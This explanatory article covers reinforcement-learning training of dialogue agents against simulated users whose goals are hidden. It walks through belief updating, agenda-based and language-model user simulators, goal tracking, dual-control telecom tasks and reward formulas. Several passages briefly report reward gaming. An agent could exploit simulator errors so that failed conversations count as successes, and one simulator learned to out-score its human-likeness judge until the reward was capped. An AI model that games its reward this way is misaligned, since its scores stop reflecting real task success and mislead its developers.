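# Training an agent against a simulated user whose goal is hidden from it

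## What is the training set-up, and why is the goal hidden?

A dialogue agent is a program that does tasks for people by talking with them, such as booking a table or changing a flight. Developers can train one by having it practise on a simulated user, a second program that plays the customer. The simulated user's instructions give it a goal for each conversation, and the agent never sees those instructions. When the conversation ends, a check scores how well the agent's actions met the goal, and training adjusts the agent based on that score. Over many thousands of conversations, the agent becomes more likely to do whatever led to good scores. Because the goal is hidden, scoring well depends partly on finding out what the user wants.

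The method is a form of reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical scores. Suppose the simulated user's goal is to find a cheap restaurant in the north of the city, book a table for four tonight, and get the restaurant's phone number. Its first message is only "I need somewhere to eat". The agent could ask a question, search a restaurant database, or book somewhere right away. Each of these is an *action*, and the agent's *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action based on everything the agent has seen so far. In an agent built on a language model, the policy is the model itself, which takes in the text so far and outputs probabilities for the next piece of text.

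A *rollout* or *episode* is one complete conversation, from the opening message to the goodbye. A *reward* is a number that the agent receives for what happens at some point in the rollout, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over the whole rollout. Kwan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods*, write the return with a discount factor $\gamma$, so that a reward $t$ turns away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The simplest case has no discounting, and every reward is zero except the last, the *terminal reward*, which is 1 if the party of four has a table booked at a cheap restaurant in the north and the user has the phone number, and 0 otherwise.

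### One conversation, step by step

Before each conversation, the training software draws a goal $g$ from a distribution $P(g)$. In practice, $P(g)$ is a long list of tasks that people or programs have written in advance. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, describes software that generates tasks in more than 20 domains. Each task has a description, a user profile and a set of scoring rubrics.

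The user then produces its first message $u_1$ from its own policy, $\pi_U(u_1\mid g)$. The agent answers with an action $a_1$ from its policy $\pi_\theta(a_1\mid h_1)$, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the model and $h_t=(u_1,a_1,\dots,u_t)$ is the history the agent sees at turn $t$. The user replies from $\pi_U(u_2\mid g,h_1,a_1)$, and so on. If the agent calls a tool, such as a restaurant search, the result joins its history and the agent acts again. At the end, the check computes a reward $R(g,\tau)$ from the goal and the whole conversation $\tau$.

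The simulated user's policy is conditioned on the goal $g$, but the agent's is not. Most of the method's distinctive features follow from this difference. Some information is usually hidden from the user too. In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026), for instance, the simulated user sees neither the agent's tool calls nor its private reasoning, just as a customer on the phone doesn't see the clerk's screen.

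| | Agent | Simulated user | Reward check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | no | yes | yes |
| What the two say to each other | yes | yes | yes |
| The agent's tool calls and their results | yes | usually not | yes, or their effect on the database |

What training tries to raise is the expected return, averaged over goals and over the conversations that each goal can produce. Leaving tool results out of the notation:

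$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{g\sim P(g)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid g)}\big[R(g,\tau)\big]$$

$$p_\theta(\tau\mid g)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_U(u_t\mid g,h_{t-1},a_{t-1})\;\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)$$

The second line gives the probability of a conversation, which is the probability of everything the user said times the probability of everything the agent did. Both policies appear in it, but training adjusts only $\theta$. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* keeps its user, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, frozen throughout.

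The outermost average is over $g$, and a single policy has to serve all goals. Two rollouts with different goals but the same opening message look identical to the agent, so it must respond to them with the same probabilities. It can reliably find cheap places in the north for one user and expensive places in the south for the next only if something makes the two histories differ.

### What the agent can work out

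The textbook framework for RL is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent sees the full state of its surroundings before each action. A conversation with a hidden goal doesn't fit, because the goal is part of the state and the agent can't see it. The right framework is the partially observable version, the POMDP. There the best an agent can do is act on its *belief*, a probability for each possible goal given the history:

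$$b_t(g)=P(g\mid h_t)\;\propto\;P(g)\prod_{i=1}^{t}\pi_U(u_i\mid g,h_{i-1},a_{i-1})$$

This is Bayes' rule. The agent's own actions drop out of the product because their probabilities don't depend on $g$, so the agent learns about the goal only from the user's replies.

This example uses invented numbers and ignores party size and time. There are three price ranges and five areas, and all fifteen combinations are equally likely. The user is equally likely to say "I need somewhere to eat" under every combination, so after that message each still has probability 1/15. When the agent asks about the area, the user answers "the north", which leaves three combinations at 1/3 each. The agent then asks about price, and the user says "nothing fancy". Suppose this simulated user says "nothing fancy" in 60% of conversations where the goal is cheap, 30% where it is moderate, and none where it is expensive.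 The belief is now 2/3 on cheap and 1/3 on moderate, and one more question would settle which is correct.

An agent built on a language model does not have to do this calculation explicitly. Its policy takes as input the whole history, which contains all the evidence the belief would be computed from, so a good enough policy can behave as if it held the right belief. But the agent's inferences will depend on two terms in the formula. The first is $P(g)$, the distribution of training goals. If nearly all of them lie in the north, an agent that assumes the north and never asks will get high returns. The second is $\pi_U$, which describes how one particular program, the simulated user, phrases things. The agent will interpret "nothing fancy" according to how that program used the phrase.

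The same point has a more formal version. In an MDP, the *transition function* gives the probability of the next state after each action. Here the next thing to arrive after the agent speaks is the user's reply, with probability

$$P(u_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)=\sum_g b_t(g)\,\pi_U(u_{t+1}\mid g,h_t,a_t)$$

The user is part of the environment, just like a web page that loads after a click. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, define the transition models they survey this way. The output of such a model can be a user reply, a web page, a terminal output or a software service's response. Bernard and Balog (2024), in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, point out that the usual statement of the RL objective leaves the user out, and they rewrite it to include the user's policy, $\pi_U$, explicitly. Changing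 the simulated user changes the agent's learning problem, and possibly its best policy. Bernard and Balog conclude that a simulator for training should copy the policy of real users as closely as possible. Nobody can observe that policy directly, so they propose comparing the dialogues that real and simulated users produce.

### Why the goal stays hidden

The first reason is that people don't state their goals in full. *ToolMind Technical Report* (2025), which describes a dataset of synthetic tool-use conversations, separates the user's intent, or what they are trying to achieve, from the query they type, such as "I need somewhere to eat". Much of a good clerk's skill lies in working out the intent from the query, and an agent can only practise this if the query leaves out part of the intent.

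The second reason is that hiding the goal gives the agent an incentive to ask questions. In the fifteen-combination example, if the agent has no other clue, a policy that books at once succeeds one time in fifteen. A policy that asks about the area and then books succeeds one time in three, and one that gets clear answers on both area and price always succeeds. If the goal were in the agent's prompt, booking at once would succeed every time, and questions couldn't improve on that. If each turn also carried a small penalty, as in some reward schemes, questions would lower the reward, and training would remove them. The result would be an agent that carries out complete instructions well but has had no practice with a person who gives incomplete ones.

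Yandex, the Russian technology company, had a related problem. In Kommersant's *Сыграть человека* ("To play a human"), Ivan Yershov, who leads agent development for Yandex's assistant Alice AI, says the model tended to make up missing details when it should have asked the user for them. His team built what he calls a toy environment, with requests that deliberately lacked necessary information, and gave the agent a negative signal whenever it went ahead without asking. He gives no figures for how well this worked.

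Keeping $g$ out of the agent's input doesn't hide the goal if the simulated user recites its whole task in the first message, so designers also tell the user to hold back. The user prompt in *CoVe* (2026), for a shop's after-sales service, tells the user to start with only part of its needs or a general intention, reveal the rest as the agent asks, and have stated every requirement by the end. Some designers also instruct the agent to ask questions. *EnvScaler* (2026), a system that generates practice environments by program, tells the agent to ask the user when it lacks essential information and no tool can supply it. An agent that asks under such a prompt may simply be following it, so its asking is weak evidence that it learned anything from the reward.

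τ-bench, a well-known test of customer-service agents, divides knowledge the same way. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) describes a simulated user who receives task instructions and an agent that has tools, company policies and whatever it can learn from the conversation. The written instructions also provide a standard for checking the outcome. When a real diner hangs up, there is usually no record of what they wanted, so judging whether the agent succeeded means asking them or guessing.

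### Why a program plays the user

RL needs conversations faster than people can supply them. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* reports results from agents after 120 training steps. If each step used 64 goals with eight conversations per goal (both numbers are illustrative), training would take 61,440 conversations. At five minutes each, a human user would need 5,120 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work, for one experiment.

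Industrial runs are larger. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super model was trained on 1.2 million rollouts. These include mathematics and code as well as dialogue, so only some of them can have involved a user. The LongCat developers report running up to 32,000 environments on roughly 400 machines.

The surveys give cost as the reason for simulating users, but there are others. Agents perform badly early in training, and Kwan and colleagues note that low-quality interactions discourage real users from continuing. A simulated user doesn't leave, and it can have the same conversation many times with no memory of earlier attempts. Several current RL algorithms depend on this, since they sample a group of attempts at one task and judge each against the group's average. A person who has to repeat that they want a cheap place in the north will explain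 it differently the second time, and will form an opinion of the agent over repeated attempts.

### Copying transcripts and comparing single replies

Imitation, also called supervised learning, is one way to train a dialogue agent with fewer resources. The model learns from recorded conversations to produce what the human operator said next. Kwan and colleagues object that this ignores the future effects of the current decision. If the operator in a transcript asked about the area first and the price second, training penalizes an agent that would have asked in the other order, even though the order doesn't matter. And when the agent does something that no operator in the transcripts did, the transcripts don't show how a user would reply.

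*GLM-4.5* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, describes an intermediate method in which the model gets a reward of 1 at each step where its tool call matches an annotated correct call in every field. The developers kept this method for tasks with clear procedures, but they write that it turns a task into a fixed sequence of decisions and prevents the model from exploring or planning for itself, so they added training on whole conversations.

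Imitation can take an agent quite far, and a simulated user can help produce the conversations it imitates. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes simulations in which a simulated user refines its requirements over many turns. The developers used the resulting conversations as training examples and report 60 points on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, without dedicated RL. Most RL projects also use imitation. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (Gao, Galley and Li, 2018) recommended training a reasonably good agent on human conversations first, then improving it with RL. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* starts from 1,580 example conversations. Starting with imitation is nearly essential when the reward is terminal, because an agent that never completes a booking scores 0 in every rollout and has nothing to learn from.

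The benefit of adding RL after imitation is clearest when one developer tests the same model after each stage. LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 scored 78.8 on τ²-bench after imitation and 87.1 after RL. When the developers added noise to the test, such as ambiguous user instructions and failing tools, the same RL training raised the score only from 58.8 to 62.2. When they also added such noise to the RL training, the model scored 67.1 on the noisy test and 88.2 on the ordinary one. All these tests used simulated customers.

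The other alternative is preference training on single replies. Annotators see a prompt and two or more responses and mark the one they prefer, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and RL then trains the agent to score well on the reward model. The GLM-4.5 developers also used this method, in a stage with about 5,000 prompts. But annotators who judge single replies have to imagine the rest of the conversation. If the prompt is "I need somewhere to eat", one reply might list five popular restaurants and another might ask about area and budget. The list looks helpful, but whether the question is better depends on what the user would have answered and what the agent would then have done. In a rollout, the simulated user answers and the agent continues from there. The rollout's score is narrower, though, because the check covers only what someone wrote into the goal. An agent that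 is curt with the diner gets the same score of 1 as a polite one unless the goal or the check covers manners.

### Where the method comes from, and who uses it

The idea is much older than language models. Kwan and colleagues credit a 1997 paper by Esther Levin, Roberto Pieraccini and Wieland Eckert with first treating the choice of a dialogue system's next move as an MDP. They list another of Eckert's papers from that year among the early simulators that base the user's behaviour on recorded dialogues. Dialogue systems at the time used speech and often misheard the user. In the 2000s Steve Young's group at Cambridge therefore built POMDP systems that did compute a belief over user goals at each turn, so that a misheard "north" changed the probabilities without committing the system to one goal. In 2007 Jost Schatzmann and others in that group published a simulator that begins each conversation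 with a random goal unknown to the system, which is the arrangement described above under different terms. By 2016 researchers at Microsoft were training neural networks this way on tasks such as booking cinema tickets. Their project page, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Goal-Oriented Dialogues* (2016), explains that they used a simulator because reinforcement learners "need an environment to operate in".

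Among developers' accounts of present-day models, *GLM-4.5* (August 2025) describes the set-up most plainly. In one class of its RL tasks, the model has to talk to "an LLM-simulated user agent to obtain complete task information" (LLM stands for large language model), and the reward is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. The developers trained specialist models on such tasks, then transferred the skill to the main model. The LongCat report (January 2026) explicitly mentions user simulators when describing the synthetic conversations used before RL. For RL itself, it describes tasks with user profiles and prompts that need varying amounts of clarification, which strongly suggests the same set-up.

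Yershov gives the most explicit description of a system's parts. Yandex uses three language models: the agent, a simulated customer that his team calls the "iron user", and a jury model that reads the whole dialogue and judges how well the agent coped. He also says that all the leading laboratories have built RL into their agents' training since 2024, and names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies working on RL environments. This is a competitor's account, and it doesn't show that these companies hide the simulated user's goal from the agent. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports RL across 21 environments, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* counts multi-turn dialogue among them, but a dialogue environment need not include a user with a hidden goal.

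## How does the simulated user turn its goal into words and actions?

The policy $\pi_U(u_t\mid g,h_{t-1},a_{t-1})$ specifies only that the user's next message depends on its goal and the conversation so far. To produce that message, a simulator has to keep track of what the user still has to say, choose what to say next, and put it into words. The classic simulators kept track with an explicit data structure. Simulators built on language models usually rely on the model instead, which makes the user sound much more natural but also allows mistakes that the older programs couldn't make, such as losing track of the goal.

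### A stack of things still to say

The best-known older design is the agenda-based simulator from Cambridge, which Schatzmann and Young (2009), in *The Hidden Agenda User Simulation Model*, describe in full. Their simulated user works with *dialogue acts*, short codes for what an utterance does. "In the north" becomes inform(area=north), and "What's the phone number?" becomes request(phone). The goal consists of constraints $C$, which describe the venue the user wants, and requests $R$, which list what the user wants to get from the agent. For the diner of the previous section:

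$$C=\{\text{type=restaurant, price=cheap, area=north, people=4, day=tonight}\}$$

$$R=\{\text{booking, phone}\}$$

The *agenda* is a stack of dialogue acts that the user has yet to perform. At the start, the program turns each constraint into an inform act and each request into a request act, and puts a goodbye at the bottom. On the user's turn, the program *pops* one or more acts off the top to form the user's message. When the agent replies, the program *pushes* one act onto the stack for each item of information in the reply. It then deletes duplicates, blank acts and requests that the agent has already answered.

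Here is the diner's stack over three turns, with the top of the stack in the first row:

| Before turn 1 | Before turn 2 | Before turn 3 | After turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| inform(type=restaurant) | inform(area=north) | negate(price=cheap) | inform(people=4) |
| inform(price=cheap) | inform(price=cheap) | inform(people=4) | inform(day=tonight) |
| inform(area=north) | inform(people=4) | inform(day=tonight) | request(booking) |
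| inform(people=4) | inform(day=tonight) | request(booking) | request(phone) |
| inform(day=tonight) | request(booking) | request(phone) | bye() |
| request(booking) | request(phone) | bye() | |
| request(phone) | bye() | | |
| bye() | | | |

On turn 1 the program pops one act off the stack, and the user says "I need somewhere to eat". The agent asks about the area. That question contains one item, so the program pushes one act, inform(area=north), onto the stack. The clean-up then deletes the older copy further down, so the area has moved to the top.

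On turn 2 the program pops two acts, and the user says "Somewhere cheap in the north". The agent mishears and asks whether the user wants a moderately priced place in the north. The price conflicts with the goal, so the program pushes a correction. The area matches, so the program pushes a blank act, which the clean-up removes. On turn 3 the user says "No, cheap", and the party size is next. When the agent eventually gives the phone number, the program records it in the goal and the clean-up deletes request(phone). When only bye() is left, the user says goodbye.

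Researchers often describe this simulator as rule-based, but *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) points out that it is really a probabilistic framework. The number of acts to pop, $n$, is random, with probabilities that depend on the type of act on top. The pushes are random too. If $A$ is the stack after the user has spoken, $A'$ is the stack after the agent's reply $a$, and $a[i]$ is the $i$-th item in that reply, then before clean-up

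$$P(A'\mid A,a,G)=\prod_i P(\text{push}_i\mid a[i],G)$$

When the agent asks for the area, the user will usually give it, but may offer the price or say nothing relevant. Schatzmann and Young limited the number of probabilities to estimate to about 900 by sorting the agent's items into roughly 30 kinds of situation and the user's pushes onto its agenda into roughly 30 kinds of response.

The stack keeps the user working toward its goal even when the agent performs badly. Early in training, the agent's moves are close to random, and a user that only reacted to them would behave aimlessly too. Because this user still has acts on its stack, it can take the initiative and bring up parts of its goal. Its main limitation is that it can't compromise. If the north has no cheap restaurants, a real diner will try another area or spend more, but Schatzmann and Young's user doesn't relax its constraints.

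In *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016), Li, Lipton and colleagues applied the design to cinema tickets and released the code. They collected 280 conversations from crowd workers, labelled them, and extracted the goals. A typical goal was to get two tickets for *Deadpool* in Seattle at nine tomorrow evening. The simulator turned acts into sentences with a hand-written template if one existed and a small neural network otherwise. When an agent worked with acts instead of sentences, an error model corrupted some of the acts, for example by deleting a detail or changing its value, to imitate a system that misunderstands people.

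The resulting user was consistent but odd. In a sample conversation it says "I want to watch at seattle" and then supplies one fact per question until the booking is complete. Agents adapted to such habits. In a related film-search task, the simulated user often gave the wrong critics' rating, and all the trained agents learned to ask for it several times. In one conversation the user answers 7.5, 7.5 again, and then 4.0. Repeating the question is sensible with this simulated user but would irritate a person.

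### Learning the user from transcripts

Writing rules for a simulated user takes time and expertise. Schatzmann and Young's colleagues refined a hand-written version of the agenda simulator over several months. An older approach is to learn the user's behaviour from recorded conversations. The earliest learned simulators, from Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini in the late 1990s, used a *bigram* model, $P(a_u\mid a_m)$, which gives the probability of each user act $a_u$ based only on the system's last act $a_m$. Estimating it mostly involves counting. If 30% of the recorded users who heard "Which area?" answered "the north", then 30% of the simulated users will give that answer too.

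This model has no goal and no memory. If the agent asks for the area twice, the answer may be north the first time and south the second. Schatzmann and Young report that such users kept changing their goals, repeating themselves and violating logical constraints. The agent can't find out what to book by questioning a user like that. Later researchers gave the model a longer stretch of the conversation, and some added an explicit goal.

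Giving the simulated user a goal makes it harder to train from transcripts, which record what people said but not what they had in mind. Some researchers labelled each turn with the state of the conversation, by hand or with a special tool. Schatzmann and Young learned their model's 900 or so probabilities without such labels. Their data was 160 conversations, labelled only with dialogue acts, between 40 people and a prototype system. Their training program begins each conversation with every possible ordering of the user's initial agenda and tracks how each stack could change after each of the system's replies. When the person says something, the program discards every stack that could not have produced it. It then adjusts the push probabilities to make the surviving histories more likely, and repeats the process. This is a form of *expectation-maximization*, a standard method for fitting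 a model when part of the data is missing.

By 2016 researchers had also trained neural networks to generate the user's turns directly from the preceding conversation. Li and colleagues were wary of using learned simulators for RL because they needed a lot of labelled data, and in situations the data didn't cover, an agent could exploit the simulator's errors to get failed conversations counted as successes. In a review two years later, Gao and colleagues thought that combining rules and learned parts often worked well.

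### A language model that plays the customer

A *role-playing simulator* replaces the stack, the act codes and the templates with a general assistant model and a written instruction. In one retail task from Yao, Shinn and colleagues' *τ-bench* (2024), the user is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop will do only the return or only the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know how much each would save. The model has to mention both requests together, and its instruction ends, "You are in debt and sad today, but very brief."

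Mei's return and exchange correspond to the old simulator's goal, but her fallback has no equivalent there. Our diner's instruction could also include a fallback, such as choosing a moderately priced restaurant if nothing cheap in the north has a table for four tonight. Nobody has to write a rule for when to use it, because the language model is supposed to recognize when it applies.

At each turn, the model receives the instruction and the conversation so far and writes the next message. Yao and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 as the user and set its *temperature*, which controls the randomness of word choice, to 1.0, so the same instruction produces a different conversation each time. When the user is finished, it sends a fixed stop marker instead of a message, and the software ends the episode. The user model therefore determines when the conversation ends, whereas the old simulator said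 goodbye only when its stack was empty.

The instruction contains everything the user wants, so the model also has to reveal it gradually. The CoVe prompt described earlier explicitly requires this. In one τ-bench conversation where this works, the user's instruction is to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home, with a second choice of keyboard if the first isn't available. The opening message gives the order number and mentions a couple of exchanges, but neither product. When the agent asks for an email address, which the instruction doesn't contain, the user declines to provide one.

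In that last exchange, the model could easily have invented an address. Gaps in the instruction are a serious problem because the user may fill them differently each time. If Mei's instruction didn't settle how she wants her refund, she might choose a gift card in one conversation and a credit card in the next, and an agent that obeyed her both times would leave the shop's database in two different states. Yao and colleagues therefore revised each instruction until they believed only one outcome was possible. They ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected those where the agent rarely succeeded. When they later examined 40 failed conversations, they still traced 4 of the failures to typos or ambiguities in the instructions. More problems surfaced afterwards. *MAD-OPD* (2026), which uses Claude Opus 4.6 as the user, describes a version of the successor benchmark with more than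 75 fixes to airline and retail tasks.

Playing the user this way also costs money. In 2024, Yao and colleagues paid about $0.23 per retail conversation to simulate the user. At that price, the 61,440 conversations in the earlier illustration would cost about $14,000. Prices vary widely between models, but the expense is one reason to want a small model that can play the user well.

### How the simulated user goes wrong

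In the agenda-based simulator, a request for the phone number stays on the stack until the agent answers it. A role-playing model has the request only as a line in its instructions, and the conversation after that line keeps growing. Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, examined about 50 conversations in which two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, played the user. They sorted the failures to follow the goal into five kinds:

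| Failure | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion | 33% | The user should return one item and exchange another, but asks to return both |
| Contradiction | 23% | The user has no credit card details to hand, but makes some up |
| Wrongful termination | 21% | The user leaves before the agent has replied, or never leaves |
| Poor length management | 12% | The user runs out of turns before raising all its bookings |
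| Misprioritization | 11% | The user keeps pressing for something impossible and neglects the rest |

Each of these errors can corrupt the reward. Suppose the simulated diner forgets that it wanted a cheap restaurant and accepts a moderate one. The reward check still uses the original goal, so an agent that did exactly what the user agreed to scores 0. If such errors are random, they add noise and slow learning. They are worse if they depend on what the agent does. If the user tends to drift from its goal in long conversations, or to leave after the third question, asking questions will earn less reward, and training will push the agent towards booking early.

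A simulated user can follow its goal perfectly and still spoil training, either by reciting the whole goal in its first message or by giving away the solution. For example, the keyboard customer's instruction includes the acceptable substitute. If the customer mentions it at the start, the agent never has to discover that the first choice is missing and ask what to do instead. Neither fault is among Mehri and colleagues' five kinds, because they were looking for departures from the goal.

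### Tracking the goal after every turn

Mehri and colleagues' remedy, *User Goal State Tracking*, brings back something like the agenda and has a language model maintain it. First, a model splits the written goal into small parts of five kinds: facts about the user (*profile*), rules for how the user behaves (*policy*), task objectives, requirements attached to those objectives, and preferences. For our diner, booking a table would be an objective, the party of four a requirement, and "you reveal little about yourself" a policy.

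After every turn, a judge model updates the status of each part. An objective or requirement starts as incomplete and can become attempted and then complete. "Attempted" means the user did its best but the agent or the shop's systems prevented it from succeeding, so that these failures don't count against the simulator. A preference counts as aligned once the user has expressed it. Profile and policy start out aligned, and a single breach makes them permanently misaligned.

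The researchers used the tracker in three stages. In the first, they put the current status list into the user model's prompt before each message. In the second, a large model, Llama-3.3-70B, played the user with the status list in its prompt and wrote out its reasoning about what remained to be done. The researchers then trained the two small models to imitate 1,000 of these conversations. In the third, they applied RL to the simulated user itself, using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same reply. Each reply earned 0.5 for each of the five categories it satisfied. The finished simulators no longer needed the status list.

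The table gives the average percentage of goal parts that the user followed or completed. Mehri and colleagues wrote the 150 goals in MultiWOZ Challenge because those in MultiWOZ, an existing collection of task dialogues, were too easy.

| Test | Qwen 7B, prompted | Qwen 7B, trained | Llama 8B, prompted | Llama 8B, trained | Llama 70B, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench airline | 82.7 | 91.5 | 81.8 | 91.2 | 90.6 |
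| τ-bench retail | 82.0 | 83.2 | 82.8 | 85.7 | 87.5 |
| MultiWOZ Challenge | 61.3 | 75.4 | 72.9 | 80.0 | 83.3 |

The airline result is encouraging because none of the training goals came from that domain and both small models overtook one roughly nine times their size. The retail gains are small. The first stage alone was also unreliable. Giving the status list to another model, Gemma-3-27B, lowered its MultiWOZ Challenge score from 83.0 to 73.9.

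The averages also hide a tradeoff between completing objectives and staying in character. On MultiWOZ Challenge, training raised Llama 8B's objectives score from 86.1 to 99.7 but lowered its profile score from 73.6 to 59.0. Policies were the weakest category almost everywhere, with the prompted models following between 18% and 66% of them. This matters for hidden-goal training because an instruction to withhold information is a policy. A simulated user without such an instruction could state its whole goal at once and score very well, because the tracker gives credit for expressing preferences whether or not the agent had to ask for them.

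The judge is least reliable on policies too, agreeing with human annotators on only 73% of policy statuses, compared with 86% of statuses overall. Tracking also supplied both the training reward and the final score, so part of the improvement may come from learning what the judge scores highly. A steadier user would plausibly give a cleaner reward, but Mehri and colleagues didn't test this, since they measured how well the simulators behave without training an agent against them.

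### Users who act as well as talk

Another way to keep the user on course is to give it less to remember. In most simulations, only the agent can change anything, and the user just talks. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds a telecom domain where the user operates a phone. The phone is a small database with 30 tools, half for reading its state and half for changing it. The agent has 13 tools for the phone company's records but can't access the phone.

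Suppose the user's mobile data has stopped working because airplane mode is on. The agent can't see this, so it asks the user to look at the status bar. The user model calls a tool that returns a readable description of the screen, and reports the result to the agent. The agent then asks the user to turn airplane mode off, the user model calls another tool, and the data connection comes back. In other tasks the agent also has to change something itself, for example by enabling roaming on the account before the phone can connect abroad.

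Barres and colleagues call this *dual control* and model it as a decentralized POMDP, in which two players each see part of the world and either can change it. The hidden information is now split between the user's instructions, which describe the complaint, and the database, which holds the cause. This limits what the simulated user can reveal. For example, it can't say that airplane mode is on if its prompt doesn't mention it and it hasn't yet checked.

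The design also keeps the user's job simple, because the user only has to use its tools when the agent asks and report what the simulated phone shows, without solving the problem itself. Barres and colleagues found errors in 16% of the telecom user's conversations and critical errors in 6%, compared with 40% and 12% for the retail user from τ-bench. The two domains differ in more than their tools, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference in error rates comes from the phone.

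Tasks of this kind are easy to produce in bulk because a program can combine individual faults into harder problems. Each fault comes with a function that creates it, such as switching airplane mode on, and another that fixes it. Barres and colleagues generated 2,285 tasks this way and selected 114 of them. They also gave some simulated users a persona, either someone comfortable with phones or someone with little technical knowledge.

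The new difficulty for the agent is giving instructions. Barres and colleagues compared ordinary runs with runs without a user, where the agent controlled the phone directly. The models of mid-2025 succeeded about 20 percentage points less often when they had to work through the user. They could often find the fix on their own but failed to get the user to carry it out. An agent can only practise that skill with a simulated user who can act.

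### Models trained to write like users

Tracking and tools help a simulated user stick to its task, but they don't make it sound like a person. Role-playing simulators are assistant models, which developers train to be thorough, polite and clear, and real customers are often none of these. An agent that practises only with articulate users gets little experience of vague or clumsy requests that it would need to ask questions to understand.

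A *fine-tuned simulator* learns from what real users wrote. The simplest method is to train a model on chat logs to predict the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. According to the 2026 survey by Li and colleagues, Naous and colleagues trained their model UserLM this way on 384,000 existing human conversations. Like other transcripts, chat logs aren't labeled with the users' goals, so developers who want to use such a model for hidden-goal training need some way to give it a goal and make it keep to it.

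Imitation has another weakness, which is that it treats the one message the real user happened to send as the only right answer. A diner who said "nothing fancy" could just as well have said "not too pricey". Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, instead reward the simulator for writing something that could pass for the user's own message. A judge model sees the user's earlier messages, the current conversation and two candidate replies, one from the real user and one from the simulator. It gives a score $s$ from 1, meaning the real reply looks more human, to 7, meaning the simulated one does. The reward is

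$$r=\frac{\min\{s,5\}-1}{6}$$

A score of $s=4$ means the judge can't tell the simulated message from the real one, and it earns a reward of 0.5. Scores of 5 or above all earn 0.67. Wang and colleagues added this cap because in early experiments the simulator learned to write messages that the judge rated as more human than the real ones, presumably by exaggerating whatever the judge took as a sign of a person.

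They started from Qwen3-8B, trained it to imitate real users, and then applied GRPO with this reward. For comparison, they trained a second version to match the content of the real reply. The data came from conversations with chatbots and from Reddit discussions. Participants recruited online read pairs of replies and chose the one they thought the real user had written. On the chatbot conversations, they chose the Turing-trained simulator's reply 57% of the time, compared with 50% for the content-matching version and 49% for imitation alone. Since 50% means readers can't tell the difference, imitation alone was already about as good as this test can measure, and the extra 7 points may mean the Turing-trained simulator again seemed slightly more human than the real users. On Reddit, the Turing-trained simulator scored 50% and imitation alone 41%, but participants found those texts harder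 to judge.

A separate judge model rated GPT-5 and a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model as barely more human-like in the user's role than the untrained 8-billion-parameter model. The large models tended to write long, heavily hedged messages, as an assistant would. This suggests that using a more capable assistant to play the user isn't enough to make the user realistic.

For hidden-goal training, the most relevant test is whether the skill carries over to conversations with a task. Wang and colleagues tested their chat-trained simulators on 100 users from MS-TOD, a collection of task dialogues. On the 7-point scale, the Turing-trained version scored 3.9, the content-matching version 3.6 and imitation 3.3. These scores measure how human the messages seem, not whether the user pursued its goal to the end, so a simulator could score well and still forget part of its goal, such as the phone number.

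## How is the reward decided when the hidden task is completed?

A simulated diner may forget to ask for the phone number, but the reward check uses the written goal, which still includes that request. The goal is *privileged information*, which means the training software uses it to compute the reward but never puts it in the agent's input. The agent doesn't see the reward during the conversation either.

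A designer who knows the goal still has to choose what to measure when scoring a conversation. The agent has no incentive to do anything the measure leaves out.

### Success minus the cost of talking

The typical reward in older dialogue systems pays for success and charges for every turn. Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Real Users*, trained a system that helps callers find restaurants in Cambridge, with the return

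$$R = 20\times\mathbb{1}_{\text{success}} - N$$

Here $N$ is the number of turns, and $\mathbb{1}_{\text{success}}$ is 1 if the system gave the caller everything they asked for about a venue that meets their constraints. The paper's example is the phone number of a cheap restaurant in the north. If our diner's conversation succeeds after six turns, the return is 14, and if it fails, the return is −6. An extra question adds a turn, so it raises the expected return if it increases the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points.

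Success can also come in degrees. Dhingra, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Towards End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Dialogue Agents for Information Access*, built KB-InfoBot, an agent that asks about details such as the actor or genre and then presents a ranked list of five films. If the film that the simulated user has in mind is at rank $r$, the return (without discounting) is

$$R=\begin{cases}\max\!\big(0,\;2\,(1-\tfrac{r-1}{5})\big)-0.1N & \text{if the film is on the list}\\[2pt] -1-0.1N & \text{if it is not}\end{cases}$$

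A conversation that runs past ten turns counts as a failure. If the right film is at the top of the list after six turns, the agent earns 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. At rank 3 it earns 0.6, and at rank 5 it earns −0.2, even though the search counts as a success. A failure after six turns earns −1.6. Moving the film up one place adds as much reward as four turns take away, so another question raises the expected reward if it moves the film up by more than a quarter of a place on average.

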